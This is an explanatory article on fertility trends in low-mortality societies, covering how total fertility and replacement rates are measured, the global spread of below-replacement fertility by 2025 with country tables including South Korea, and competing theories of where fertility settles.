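# Why fertility trends in low-mortality societies are hard to extrapolate, and what South Korea does and does not show

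## What is the demographic transition, and how is fertility measured?

The demographic transition is the shift of a population from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first. The transition began in Europe around 1800, and Vogl (2026), in *Controversy and Consensus on the Demographic Transition*, describes it as under way or complete in virtually every population. Most demographers credit the classic description to Frank Notestein, who published it in 1945, although Warren Thompson had described something similar in 1929. The transition accounts well for the enormous growth of the world's population over the past two centuries. It is much less informative about what birth rates do afterwards, which is the open question in countries such as South Korea, where almost every child survives and the yearly fertility rate has dropped below one child per woman.

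### Counting births

The simplest measures need only a count of births, deaths and people. The crude birth rate is the number of live births in a year per 1,000 people, and the crude death rate is the number of deaths per 1,000. Subtracting the death rate from the birth rate gives natural growth, and adding net migration gives total population growth.

Crude rates can mislead because they depend on how old the population is. Vogl points out that Nigeria and Japan have the same crude death rate, although the Japanese face a lower risk of death at every age and live about thirty years longer. The rates match because Japan has far more old people. Age affects crude birth rates too. A country with a large share of pensioners will record few births per 1,000 people, even if its young women are having many children.

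Demographers therefore prefer the total fertility rate (TFR), the number of children a woman would have if she lived through one year's birth rates at every age. To work it out, they divide the year's births to women of each age by the number of women of that age, and add up the results. With five-year age groups each rate counts five times, because a woman spends five years in each group. In an imaginary country the sum might look like this:

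| Age of women | Births in the year per 1,000 women | Children per woman over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 20–24 | 36 | 0.18 |
| 25–29 | 90 | 0.45 |
| 30–34 | 110 | 0.55 |
| 35–39 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 40–44 | 10 | 0.05 |
| All ages | 300 | 1.50 |

The TFR in this table is 1.5. It may not describe any actual woman's life, because the 22-year-olds and the 42-year-olds in the table are different people who grew up in different times. Completed cohort fertility avoids this problem by measuring the average number of children actually born to women of one birth year by the end of their childbearing years. But it can't be known until those years are over, which for women born in 2000 will be in the 2040s. The two measures can diverge, for instance when women put off having children (the tempo effect). Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*,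 observe that policies to encourage births can change the yearly figures a great deal while barely changing how many children women end up with.

### Replacement fertility

Replacement fertility is the TFR at which each generation of women is replaced by one of equal size, without migration. It follows from two facts about a population. One is the sex ratio at birth. Where 1.05 boys are born for every girl, which is about the usual ratio, women must have 2.05 children to have one daughter. The other is survival. If 98 per cent of girls live to the age at which women typically have children, then each woman needs slightly more than one daughter, 1/0.98 to be exact, for one to take her place. Putting the two together:

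replacement fertility = (1 + boys born per girl) / (share of women who survive to childbearing age) = 2.05 / 0.98 = 2.09

This is where the familiar replacement rate of 2.1 comes from. If only half of all girls survived to childbearing age, the rate would be 2.05/0.5, or 4.1 children per woman. Survival was roughly that low for most of history. A 2024 review article, *Population decline*, puts the average for Neolithic women at four to six children, at least half of whom died before sexual maturity.

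The formula is an approximation because women have children at different ages. Gietel-Basten and Scherbov (2019), in *Is half the world's population really below 'replacement-rate'?*, weight survival to each age from 15 to 50 by the share of childbearing at that age. They estimate that the world replacement level was 2.96 in the early 1950s and 2.29 in 2010–15. In 2010–15, it ranged from 2.06 in Luxembourg and Macao to about 2.7 in Chad, the Central African Republic and Nigeria. In England and Wales, it was still about 2.6 in 1910.

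So the replacement rate of 2.1 applies to places where few people die young. For the world as a whole, Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026), in *Demographic Transitions*, think 2.2 is more accurate. *Demographic Transitions Across Time and Space* (Delventhal, Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, 2024) explains that the global rate is higher because parents in many Asian countries have an unusually high proportion of boys and more women in Africa die before the end of their childbearing years. In round numbers, a sex ratio of 1.07 boys per girl and 94 per cent survival give a replacement rate of 2.07/0.94, or 2.20. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts world fertility at 2.25, so using 2.2 instead of 2.1 cuts the margin above replacement from 0.15 to 0.05.

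Dividing the TFR by replacement fertility gives the size of each generation of women relative to the previous one. In the imaginary country above, with 98 per cent survival, this ratio is 1.5/2.09, or 0.72, so each generation is 72 per cent the size of the one before. After three generations at that rate, there are 37 women for every 100 in the original generation.

### What low mortality does to the forecasting problem

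When many children die, population growth depends heavily on how many survive. Swedish records, the oldest national series in the world, show that 270 of every 1,000 infants died in their first year in 1800, 107 in 1900 and 3 in 2000. Changes that large alter how much growth a given birth rate produces. Vogl calculates that when life expectancy doubles from the levels usual before or during the transition, the total fertility rate has to fall by 47 per cent to keep long-run growth unchanged.

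A good part of the historical fall in fertility compensated for better survival. Malani and Jacob (2024), in *A New Measure of Surviving Children that Sheds Light on Long-term Trends*, multiply births per woman by the chance that a child lives through working age, and apply this measure to 165 countries from 1950 to 2019. They find that, on average, 36 per cent of the fall in the TFR only offset better survival. Until 1990, falling fertility typically left the number of surviving children per woman roughly unchanged, but since then it has reduced that number.

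Once nearly everyone survives to childbearing age, further gains in survival barely lower replacement fertility. Raising survival from 50 to 75 per cent lowers it from 4.1 to 2.7, but raising survival from 98 to 100 per cent lowers it only from 2.09 to 2.05, the minimum. Longer life in old age still increases the population, but the increase is not repeated in each generation. If annual births are constant and people live 85 years on average, the population settles at 85 times the yearly number of births. If they live 90 years, it settles about 6 per cent higher and then stops growing. Fertility below replacement, by contrast, makes each generation smaller than the one before.

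Long-run population size then depends on fertility and migration. Migration does not affect the world total, but it can matter a great deal for single countries, and the United Nations projects that immigration will soften population decline in 50 countries and areas. Fertility is harder to forecast than survival. When survival is already at 98 per cent, a forecast of it is likely to be only slightly wrong, whereas a country with a TFR of 1.5 might fall to 1.0 or return to 2.0, and the arithmetic of replacement gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

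### The stages of the transition

Textbooks commonly divide the transition into four stages. In the first, both death and birth rates are high, and the population grows slowly if at all. In the second, the death rate falls while the birth rate stays high, and growth accelerates. In the third, the birth rate falls too, and growth slows. In the fourth, both rates are low. World population growth has followed this pattern, rising to a peak of just over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and since dropping below 1 per cent.

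Sweden roughly followed the pattern. Its death rate began to fall around 1800 and its TFR only around 1880, and the fall in births did not catch up with the fall in deaths until about 1920. France is the well-known exception, where fertility fell many decades before mortality. Sweden also started from a lower TFR than most populations outside Europe, around 4.5 rather than 6 or more, because many Swedish women married late or not at all.

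Fernández-Villaverde and Guner turn this description into something they can fit to data. They use crude rates, in spite of the weakness described above, because these go back much further than the TFR: the collection that they built with Matthew Delventhal covers 186 countries and more than 250 years. They treat births and deaths separately, and so need three stages for each rate: a high plateau, a straight-line decline and a low plateau. If H is the high level, L the low level, and the decline runs from year *a* to year *b*, the model for the rate in year *t* is

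- up to year *a*: H
- between *a* and *b*: H × (b − t)/(b − a) + L × (t − a)/(b − a)
- from year *b* on: L

plus a random error in each year. For any pair of dates, ordinary least squares gives the best H and L, and a search through the possible pairs finds the dates that fit best. Nothing in the method requires deaths to fall first, or the two low plateaus to coincide, so a population may end the transition growing or shrinking. Where the records catch only part of the story, a country gets a cut-down version with one or two of the stages.

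The clearest result is that later fertility transitions have been faster. Denmark's birth rate fell by 0.20 births per 1,000 people a year in a transition that lasted from 1886 to 1983, and Turkey's fell by 0.61 in one that lasted from 1959 to 2009. Completed transitions that started before 1870 lasted more than 150 years on average, those that started between 1930 and 1960 about 50, and those that started after 1990 about 10. The last figure overstates the acceleration, because a transition that began after 1990 could be complete by now only if it was quick. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner also compare the slopes of the declines, which lets them include unfinished transitions, and they still find an acceleration. Starts one century later are associated with declines steeper by about 0.3 births per 1,000 people a year. But start date, income and initial birth rate together account for only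 17 per cent of the variation in slopes across 128 countries, so the acceleration, though well established on average, is a poor guide to any one country.

Income is a poor guide to when fertility starts to decline. Average GDP per head at the onset of decline stayed between roughly $1,800 and $2,900 (in 2011 international dollars) for every group of countries that started before 1990, but the wide spread around the average is evidence against an income threshold. The standard deviation was never more than 0.48 times the mean among countries that started before 1960, but it was 1.64 times the mean for those that started between 1960 and 1990, and 1.44 times for those that started later. Some countries had many times the income of others when their decline began. A country was also more likely to start once its close neighbours had.

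The model cannot predict where fertility will settle. Its final segment is flat by assumption, and L is just the average birth rate after the best-fitting end date. Britain's final plateau begins in 1939, so a single level covers both the post-war baby boom and the much lower birth rates of the decades that followed. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner do not treat the plateau as the level where fertility will stay; they report that most countries with a TFR of 2.1 or less in 2010 had a lower one in 2023. A different model, which Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick fitted to data from 236 countries since 1950, does not assume a final plateau. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), 219 of the country-specific trends point downwards and none is levelling off.

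### Momentum, projections and forecasts

A population can keep growing for decades after its fertility drops below replacement. This is an example of population momentum, which is growth or decline that continues after fertility changes because of the existing age structure. Where past fertility was high, there are many young women, and even if they have only two children each, births outnumber deaths. China's TFR fell below 2.1 more than three decades ago, but deaths have outnumbered births there only in the last few years. The United Nations attributes 79 per cent of the world's projected growth to 2054, about 1.4 billion people, to today's youthful age structure. Bongaarts (2009), in *Human population growth and the demographic transition*, lists three conditions for natural growth to reach zero and stay there: fertility at replacement, mortality no longer falling, and an age structure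 that has had time to adjust, which takes many decades.

Momentum also works in the other direction. After a long period of low fertility there are few young women, so a return to 2.1 children per woman would not stop the decline for a generation or more. Momentum also makes low fertility easy to overlook. By 2010–15 fertility in Europe had been below replacement for over thirty years, as the 2018 article *The time to decline* recounts, yet the fastest natural decrease anywhere, in Bulgaria, was 0.57 per cent a year.

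A population projection is a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions. It is easily confused with a forecast, which is a statement of what is expected to happen. A projection that assumes South Korea's TFR will return to 2.1 next year may be calculated correctly even though nobody expects that to happen. The long-run scenarios in *Long-term population projections*, a 2024 article, are projections because they describe what would happen if fertility followed a given path.

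The United Nations publishes a medium variant between a high and a low one, which assume half a child more and half a child fewer per woman from the mid-2030s on, according to Our World in Data, a website that republishes the figures. Its *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) calls all of these "projections, not predictions". The medium variant has changed between editions. In the 2019 edition, world population reached 10.9 billion in 2100 and was still growing; in the 2022 edition, it peaked at 10.4 billion in 2086; in the 2024 edition, it peaks at just under 10.3 billion in 2084. The United Nations also now puts the probability of a peak within this century at 80 per cent, which is a forecast, so it seems fair to check old medium variants against what actually happened.

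## How far had below-replacement fertility spread by 2025?

In 2024, 131 of the world's 237 countries and areas (55 per cent) had a TFR below 2.1, according to the UN Population Division's *World Fertility 2024* (2025). They were home to 68 per cent of the world's people. The share of people is higher mainly because China and India, which together hold more than a third of humanity, are both below 2.1. The count of countries and areas gives each one equal weight regardless of population, and it includes 44 territories and other areas, such as Saint Helena, that are not members of the United Nations.

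The number of countries with below-replacement fertility can rise without increasing their share of the world's people. The UN expects 174 countries and areas, or 73 per cent, to have fertility below 2.1 births per woman in 2054, and to hold 68 per cent of the world's people, the same share as such countries hold now. Many low-fertility populations will have shrunk by then, while several high-fertility ones will have grown a great deal.

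The UN's estimates end in 2023, so the figures for 2024 are projections from the medium variant. There is no UN estimate for 2025 either, because no new edition has replaced *World Population Prospects 2024*, which the UN Population Division still presented as its flagship report in October 2026. In the medium variant, Indonesia and Panama drop below 2.1 in 2025. Indonesia alone, with about 280 million people, would raise the population share to roughly 71 per cent.

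The count also uses the same threshold, 2.1, for every country. Replacement level is higher where many women die young, so a country with fertility slightly above 2.1 may be below its own replacement level and not be counted among the 131.

### The spread by region

Below-replacement fertility predates the UN's figures, which start in 1950. Weil (2024), in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*, recounts that many rich countries were near or below replacement between the world wars. Their populations kept growing only because of momentum. The baby boom then raised fertility in most of them back above replacement. The lasting spread began in Europe and Japan and reached most other regions over the following half-century.

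| Region | TFR in 1994 | TFR in 2024 | First year below 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Northern America, Australia and New Zealand | 1.63 | 1.48 | 1973 |
| Eastern and South-Eastern Asia | 1.98 | 1.34 | 1993 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2.98 | 1.80 | 2014 |
| Central and Southern Asia | 3.92 | 2.24 | 2033 (projected) |
| Northern Africa and Western Asia | 3.96 | 2.71 | 2062 (projected) |
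| Oceania without Australia and New Zealand | 4.46 | 3.00 | 2071 (projected) |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 6.06 | 4.26 | 2092 (projected) |

Fertility first fell below 2.1 births per woman in Japan in 1957 and in Hungary in 1959. Finland, Germany (West and East combined), the United States, Britain, France and Italy followed between 1969 and 1976. In East Asia, Singapore fell below 2.1 in 1975, Hong Kong in 1980, Taiwan and South Korea in 1984, Thailand in 1990 and China in 1991. By 1994 the UN counted 72 countries and areas that had fallen below 2.1 and stayed there.

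Another 63 joined them over the next thirty years, most of them outside Europe. Cuba had been below 2.1 since 1978, but the large countries of Latin America fell below it much later: Chile in 1999, Brazil in 2002, Colombia in 2009, Mexico in 2016 and Argentina in 2018. Iran's rate fell from 3.24 in 1994 to below 2.1 in just five years. Tunisia also fell below 2.1 in 1999, followed by the United Arab Emirates in 2006 and Turkey in 2010. Further east, Viet Nam did so in 1998, Malaysia in 2013, and India and the Philippines in 2020.

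Regional averages hide much of the variation between countries. Central and Southern Asia is still above 2.1, although India is below it, because Pakistan has a rate of 3.55 and Afghanistan 4.76. Western Asia includes both the United Arab Emirates, at 1.21, and Yemen, at 4.50. Sub-Saharan Africa is more uniform. Its low-fertility exceptions are islands such as Mauritius and Cabo Verde, and the lowest rate on the mainland is South Africa's 2.20. Nigeria is at 4.38 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo at 5.98.

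Crossing dates vary with the definition. The UN's table gives the first year below 2.1. Weil dates Japan's crossing later, to 1974, because the rate hovered around replacement for much of the time between the UN's date and then. Weil also puts Brazil's crossing in 2005, three years after the UN's date. In a few rare cases, fertility has risen back above replacement. Kazakhstan was below 2.1 from 1996 to 2003 and above 3.0 by 2020, and Mongolia, which first crossed in 2003, is now at 2.63.

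### Low fertility outside the rich countries

Yamada (2026), in *Sustainability Challenges of Entering Population Decline at Low Income Levels*, looked up how rich each country was when its fertility rate fell below 2.1. Grouped by the World Bank's current income classes, 75 of 87 high-income economies had recorded a rate below 2.1 at some point by 2023, as had 34 of 54 upper-middle-income economies, 7 of 50 lower-middle-income ones and 1 of 25 low-income ones (North Korea). Low fertility is therefore still unusual among the poorer half of the world's countries, though not as a share of their population, because the seven lower-middle-income economies include India.

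When countries most recently crossed replacement fertility, median GDP per head was $18,374 among today's high-income countries, $9,263 among upper-middle-income ones and $8,205 among lower-middle-income ones, in 2017 dollars adjusted for price differences. Yamada concludes that poorer countries now reach replacement at an earlier stage of development than rich countries did, and attributes this to urbanisation and the quick spread of schooling, health care and contraception.

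Part of the gap arises because countries are sorted by their current income. A lower-middle-income country that fell below replacement five years ago was almost certainly not rich at the time. The 43 countries in that class that have not yet fallen below replacement may also be richer by the time they do. Still, the figures show that a country can reach below-replacement fertility without first becoming rich.

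### Twelve countries

The next table gives UN figures for twelve countries. Those for 1994 are estimates and those for 2024 are projections.

| Country | First year below 2.1 | TFR in 1994 | TFR in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2020 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| France | 1975 | 1.67 | 1.64 |
| United States | 1972 | 1.99 | 1.62 |
| Finland | 1969 | 1.84 | 1.29 |
| Japan | 1957 | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Italy | 1976 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
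| Thailand | 1990 | 1.93 | 1.20 |
| Chile | 1999 | 2.38 | 1.14 |
| China | 1991 | 1.63 | 1.01 |
| Singapore | 1975 | 1.47 | 0.95 |
| Taiwan | 1984 | 1.77 | 0.86 |
| South Korea | 1984 | 1.67 | 0.73 |

The UN estimates fertility by fitting a statistical model to whatever data a country has. It prefers registered births, and adds surveys and censuses where registers are missing or incomplete. Countries such as Finland and Japan register practically every birth, so their estimates need little modelling. India's fertility is harder to estimate because its sources can differ widely. For 2019, a national health survey gave 43 births per 1,000 women aged 15–19, and the official sample registration system gave 12. Over five years of age, that difference adds up to about 0.15 children per woman, enough to raise India's rate from 1.96 back to 2.1 if nothing at other ages offset it. The UN's own figure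 for that age group in 2024 is 13, close to the registration system's.

Some countries have more recent national statistics based on registered births. Singapore recorded a rate of 0.97 in 2023 and, according to the Russian news site АПН's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026), 0.87 in 2025, with about 27,500 births to residents. South Korea's rate rose from 0.72 in 2023 to around 0.8 in 2025, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. The United States' rate has reached a historic low of 1.6, according to Chamie's *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (2026).

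A comparison of 1994 with 2024 makes France and Italy look stable, but neither was. France's rate climbed to 2.02 by 2010 and then lost the whole of the gain. Italy's rose from 1.2 to about 1.4 before the pandemic and returned to 1.2. Falls after 2010 were steep in many places that already had low fertility, as these UN estimates, taken from Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, illustrate:

| Country or territory | TFR in 2010 | TFR in 2023 | Change |
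|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2.02 | 1.64 | −19% |
| Uruguay | 2.01 | 1.41 | −30% |
| Sweden | 1.97 | 1.43 | −28% |
| Norway | 1.94 | 1.41 | −28% |
| Finland | 1.86 | 1.28 | −31% |
| Chile | 1.84 | 1.17 | −37% |
| China | 1.69 | 1.00 | −41% |
| Puerto Rico | 1.62 | 0.94 | −42% |
| South Korea | 1.23 | 0.72 | −41% |
| Hong Kong | 1.12 | 0.72 | −36% |

Fernández-Villaverde and Guner chose these as striking cases, so the typical fall is smaller. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) follows a broader group of 55 countries and territories where the fertility rate had dropped below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them, the rate later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point. But 32 of those 40 have since fallen back below 1.5, and more than half of the 55 are now at or below the lowest level they had reached by 2006.

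### Has the world as a whole crossed?

The UN puts world fertility at 2.25 births per woman and expects it to reach 2.1 in 2050. A decade ago, the UN expected this to happen in 2073. The Wittgenstein Centre, a demographic research centre in Austria, projects that fertility will fall below 2.1 between 2045 and 2050, and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, at the University of Washington, projects that it will do so in 2030.

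In August 2024, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde argued in The Spectator's *The global fertility crisis is already here* that world fertility had fallen below replacement in 2023. He puts the replacement threshold at 2.21 rather than 2.1, to allow for the world's sex ratio at birth and female mortality. He then lowers the estimate of world fertility to 2.18, because in many countries with reliable records the births counted in 2023 were 10 to 20 per cent below the UN's estimates. The gap was wider in Colombia, which counted 510,000 births against a UN estimate of 705,000.

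The case for a higher threshold is strong, and the choice matters even if the UN is right about births. If world fertility fell in a straight line from 2.25 in 2024 to 2.1 in 2050, it would pass 2.2 in about 2033. Raising the threshold from 2.1 to 2.2 would therefore bring the date of below-replacement fertility forward by about seventeen years. Gietel-Basten and Scherbov's estimate of the world replacement level for 2010–15 was even higher, at 2.29. If that still held, the UN's estimate of 2.25 for 2024 would already be below replacement, though falling mortality must have lowered the threshold since then.

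The correction to births is harder to judge. For the world average to be 2.21 rather than 2.25, the UN must have overestimated world births by just under 2 per cent, or about 2.3 million out of 132 million. Colombia accounts for 195,000 of these. Other countries may contribute too. Pielke's *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think* quotes Fernández-Villaverde's rates of 1.06 for Colombia, 1.44 for Iran and 1.48 for Turkey, where the UN has 1.63, 1.68 and 1.62. All three countries are below 2.1 on either set of figures, so these disagreements affect the world average but not the count of 131 countries.

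Estimates of world fertility depend heavily on places with poor records. The 63 countries and areas that the UN expects to stay above 2.1 until at least 2054, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, had 57 million births in 2024. If the UN has overestimated births there by 4 per cent, correcting that alone would lower the world rate to 2.21. An error of that size is quite possible. Countries with data from 2022 or 2023 accounted for only 15 per cent of the world's 2024 births to women aged 15–19, one of the few groups for which the UN publishes such a breakdown. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner note that recent surveys suggest fertility in some African countries is lower than the standard figures.

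Errors can also go the other way. When the UN compared recent trends with its earlier expectations, it found that fertility had fallen faster than expected in Kenya, Niger, Nigeria, Uganda and Zambia, but more slowly in Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Pakistan and several other countries. Fernández-Villaverde's own estimate for 2023 was between 2.1 and 2.2, as reported in May 2024 in Omnia's *Suddenly There Aren’t Enough Babies. The Whole World Is Alarmed*. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) write only that humanity is "likely" below replacement as of 2026. That seems fair, because global fertility is so close to replacement that the difference is smaller than the plausible errors in the data, and nobody can name the year of crossing with confidence.

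### Below replacement, but growing or shrinking?

Although 68 per cent of people live in countries with a TFR below 2.1, the United Nations estimates that only 28 per cent live in countries whose population has already peaked. Momentum explains much of the difference. Japan's rate fell below replacement for good in 1974, but deaths did not exceed births until 2005, and the population did not start to decline until 2012. Such delays are normal. The UN looked at 132 countries and areas that have reached replacement since 1994 or are projected to do so by 2100. Two thirds of them keep growing for at least another thirty years, and only seven peak in the year they reach replacement.

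Migration can lengthen or remove the delay between fertility falling below replacement and the population starting to shrink. Deaths have exceeded births in Germany for several decades, yet its population has grown because of immigration. The UN expects the populations of Australia, Canada, France, Sweden, Britain and the United States to still be growing in 2054. But in Armenia, Georgia and Moldova, so many people left that the population peaked around 1990, two or three years before fertility fell below replacement.

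In the long run, how far a country's TFR is below 2.1 matters more than whether it is below. The UN's count of countries below replacement treats a TFR of 1.9 the same as a TFR of 0.9. With 98 per cent survival to childbearing age, a TFR of 1.9 makes each generation 91 per cent the size of the one before, and a TFR of 0.9 makes it 43 per cent. After three generations, 100 women have 75 successors at 1.9 and 8 at 0.9. If generations are thirty years apart, their size halves in a little over two centuries at 1.9 and in about 25 years at 0.9.

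Fernández-Villaverde and Guner compare a country's current population with the one that its current yearly births would sustain if people lived 85 years. The implied long-run decline is 61 per cent for South Korea, 49 per cent for Japan, 47 per cent for China and 40 per cent for Spain. The calculation holds yearly births constant. If fertility stays where it is and migration does not make up the shortfall, births will keep falling as generations shrink, and the eventual decline will be larger.

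Of the 131 countries and areas below 2.1 in 2024, 36 were below 1.4, and eight of those were at about 1.0 or less: China, Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Ukraine and Puerto Rico. India, Mexico, the Philippines and Viet Nam were all between 1.8 and 2.0. Most of these four fell below 2.1 recently, but they are not necessarily at an earlier point on the same path, because the time a country has spent below 2.1 is a poor guide to how low its rate is. Chile fell below 2.1 twenty-four years after France did, and its rate is now lower by half a child.

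## Does any theory say where fertility settles once deaths are few?

Transition theory gives a good reason for birth rates to fall when death rates do. Parents who want two surviving children need fewer births once nearly every child survives. Economists add that schooling makes each child more expensive and that parents with better-paid work give up more income to spend time on children, so couples have fewer children and spend more on each. Neither argument implies that fertility will settle at replacement level, about 2.1 births per woman. The survival argument leads to two births only if parents want two surviving children, and many might want one. The costs of schooling and lost income also don't stop rising when a country reaches replacement.

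For a population to settle at replacement, something would have to push births up when there are too few and down when there are too many. Pre-industrial populations had roughly this kind of force. When people became scarce, land per head and wages rose, couples could afford to marry earlier, and fewer of their children died. In a rich country with low mortality, survival can hardly improve, and if a labour shortage raises wages, parents give up more income by staying at home. Couples also have no reason to consider the national TFR when deciding whether to have a second child.

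Classical models of the transition predicted that birth and death rates would stabilise at about the same level (Gaddy, 2021, *A decade of TFR declines suggests no relationship between development and sub-replacement…*). In 1973 the economist Richard Easterlin proposed a mechanism that could reverse a decline in fertility. People born in small cohorts face less competition for jobs, so they have more children, and those larger cohorts then have fewer. The resulting cycles need not centre on 2.1 children per woman, and Japan and Italy have had small cohorts reaching adulthood for years without an upswing. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner write that convergence to replacement is "not automatic". *The Low Fertility Trap Hypothesis* (Lutz, Skirbekk and Testa, 2006) started from the assessment that social science had no good theory of whether low fertility would recover, stay put or keep falling.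 Several theories now exist, but they disagree even about the direction.

### Recovery through development and gender equality

The most optimistic account to gain wide attention came from Myrskylä, Kohler and Billari (2009), in *Advances in development reverse fertility declines*. They compared national TFRs with the Human Development Index (HDI), a United Nations score between 0 and 1 that combines life expectancy, schooling and income. In data up to 2005, fertility fell as the HDI rose to about 0.86. Above that level, a higher HDI was associated with higher fertility, giving a J-shaped curve.

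Gender equality is a plausible mechanism. Where women have the same education and careers as men but still do most of the childcare, having a child can mean giving up a career. Women can have both when fathers, employers and the state take on more of the work. In a follow-up paper, *High development and fertility* (2011), Myrskylä, Kohler and Billari attributed the reversal to gender equality and births at older ages, and expected fertility to rise only part of the way. The 2009 paper, as quoted in National Geographic's *Fertility rates climb back up in the most developed countries*, rules out a return to above-replacement fertility.

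Ron Lesthaeghe and Iñaki Permanyer argued in 2014 that the J-shaped pattern was a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears within the separate groups. Northern and western Europe is more developed than southern and eastern Europe and has higher fertility, so pooling the two makes development appear to raise fertility. Within each half of the continent, they found no positive relationship and possibly a negative one. John Bongaarts and Tomáš Sobotka found that the fertility increases behind the J shape were negligible after correcting for the timing of births and for how many children women already had.

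The declines after 2010 weakened the finding further. Gaddy followed the 27 countries that had reached an HDI of 0.8 by 2000 (the United Nations had changed its formula, and 0.8 on the new scale corresponds roughly to 0.86 on the old). Their TFRs rose by an average of 0.11 between 2000 and 2010, then fell by 0.16 between 2010 and 2018. Only Israel, Czechia and Germany had notable increases after 2010. Across a larger set of 40 countries, an increase of 0.05 in the HDI was associated with a change of −0.03 in the TFR, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Restricting the comparison to countries with high gender equality did not restore the relationship. Postponed births can't explain the whole decline, because a TFR adjusted for timing also fell, by a median of 0.125 in the 23 countries with suitable data.

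The Nordic countries are the strongest evidence against this account because they had been its best examples. They combine very high development with as much gender equality as exists anywhere. The account predicted that fertility would rise, but in Finland, Norway and Sweden the TFR fell by 28 to 31 per cent between 2010 and 2023. How much this will reduce the number of children Nordic women end up having is a separate question. Using data up to 2023, Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz find that the relationship across countries is clearly negative again, according to IIASA, the research institute in Austria where both work.

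The original finding may still have been right about its own period. A study of American states by the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research in Germany (MPIDR, 2025) reports that fertility did recover at advanced stages of development before 2010. Since then it has declined in every state, regardless of development, which suggests that something changed around that year. Forecasters would still need to know whether the earlier relationship will return. Gaddy also looked at a longer record, measuring development only by how long people live and how equal their lifespans are. At every high level of development, almost every TFR between 1.2 and 2.0 had occurred in at least one country.

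### Low fertility through changed values

In the 1980s, the demographers Ron Lesthaeghe and Dirk van de Kaa gave a less hopeful account, which they called the second demographic transition. They argued that as people become richer and more secure, they value autonomy and self-fulfilment more and family obligations less. People then live together without marrying, postpone having children, and want fewer or none. On this view, fertility remains below replacement indefinitely, because people who have few children are living as they wish.

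Surveys lend this some support. In *Falling Fertility*, Fernández, Berniell and Onofri (2026) used two cross-national surveys, each repeated after about a decade, to find which attitudes changed along with people's plans for children. Between 2012 and 2022 the average ideal number of children fell from 2.42 to 2.31. Over a similar period the share of respondents who intended to have a child within three years fell from 28 to 21 per cent. The largest contributor to this fall was a decline in the belief that women or men need children to be fulfilled. People also increasingly saw children as interfering with their parents' freedom. Conflict between work and family and changes in who does the housework contributed little, which is also some evidence against the previous account.

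Data on births fit too. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, documents falling completed fertility and rising childlessness at every age it covers. It concludes that short-term changes in incomes or prices cannot explain such a widespread decline, and attributes it to "shifting priorities" among adults. Geruso and Spears add that completed fertility has not rebounded where it has fallen low.

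But the average ideal is still above two, and if people had as many children as they call ideal, these countries would be above replacement. The ideal fell by only 0.11 in a decade when several countries' TFRs fell by half a child. Perhaps people give a polite answer when surveys ask for their ideal, and their intentions, which fell by a quarter, are the better guide. Or perhaps something prevents people from having the children they want. Hannusch and Yum (2026) review explanations of the second kind, including disagreement between spouses, the demands of modern parenting, and labour market rules. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in attitude surveys, since someone still childless at 40 may come to think that a fulfilled life does not require children.

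Even if the account is correct, it predicts which way fertility will move but not where it will settle. A change in people's values is compatible with a TFR of either 1.7 or 0.7.

### A fall that feeds on itself

Lutz, Skirbekk and Testa propose a three-part "low-fertility trap" through which low fertility could cause still lower fertility. The demographic part is negative population momentum, in which fewer births now mean fewer potential parents later. The sociological part is that young people who grow up among small families come to see them as normal and want fewer children than their parents did. The economic part is that the ageing that follows low fertility reduces young adults' incomes while their material aspirations keep rising, so that they feel too poor to start a family. Easterlin, by contrast, expected small cohorts to prosper.

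Only the last two parts can lower the TFR. Momentum reduces the number of births, but a country with half as many young women can have the same number of births per woman. Much of the downward spiral in birth numbers comes from momentum, so it is not evidence that fertility rates will fall.

Even with feedback, fertility can level off. Suppose an outside change lowers fertility by 0.2, and the next generation, having grown up with smaller families, lowers its own by half that drop, the one after by half again, and so on. The total fall is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + … = 0.4, so the feedback doubles the original drop and then dies out. Fertility falls without levelling off only if each generation passes on the whole drop or more. The hypothesis doesn't specify the strength of the feedback, which determines whether fertility settles at a somewhat lower plateau or collapses.

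Ideal family size has fallen, as the sociological part of the trap hypothesis requires, but slowly, by 0.11 in a decade. The main evidence against a trap is that fertility has risen again in countries where it was low. Czechia's TFR was below 1.35 when the country reached an HDI of 0.8 in 2000, and it rose by 0.20 between 2010 and 2018, while fertility fell in nearly all other rich countries. Most of the other countries and territories that had dropped below 1.5 by 2006 also recovered for a while. Such recoveries are partly just the end of postponement, and most of these countries have since fallen back. A weak trap would explain these relapses, but a permanent change in values would explain them equally well. They therefore count against the idea that development brings lasting recovery, but they don't favour the trap over its rivals.

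### Modernity, and children in whole numbers

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick approach the problem from the data. They fit a single-factor model to fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950. A model of this type splits each country's history into a component that all countries share, each with its own sensitivity to it, and a part that belongs to the country alone. In general form:

fertility in a country = sensitivity × common component + the country's own trend + noise

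They find that the common component peaked in 1978 and that the country trends now drive fertility down. Of these trends, 219 are negative and none is levelling off. If that is right, there is no single worldwide shock whose passing would bring fertility back. The decline is also strongest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. Several popular explanations, such as one based on the careers of graduates in rich countries, would not predict this.

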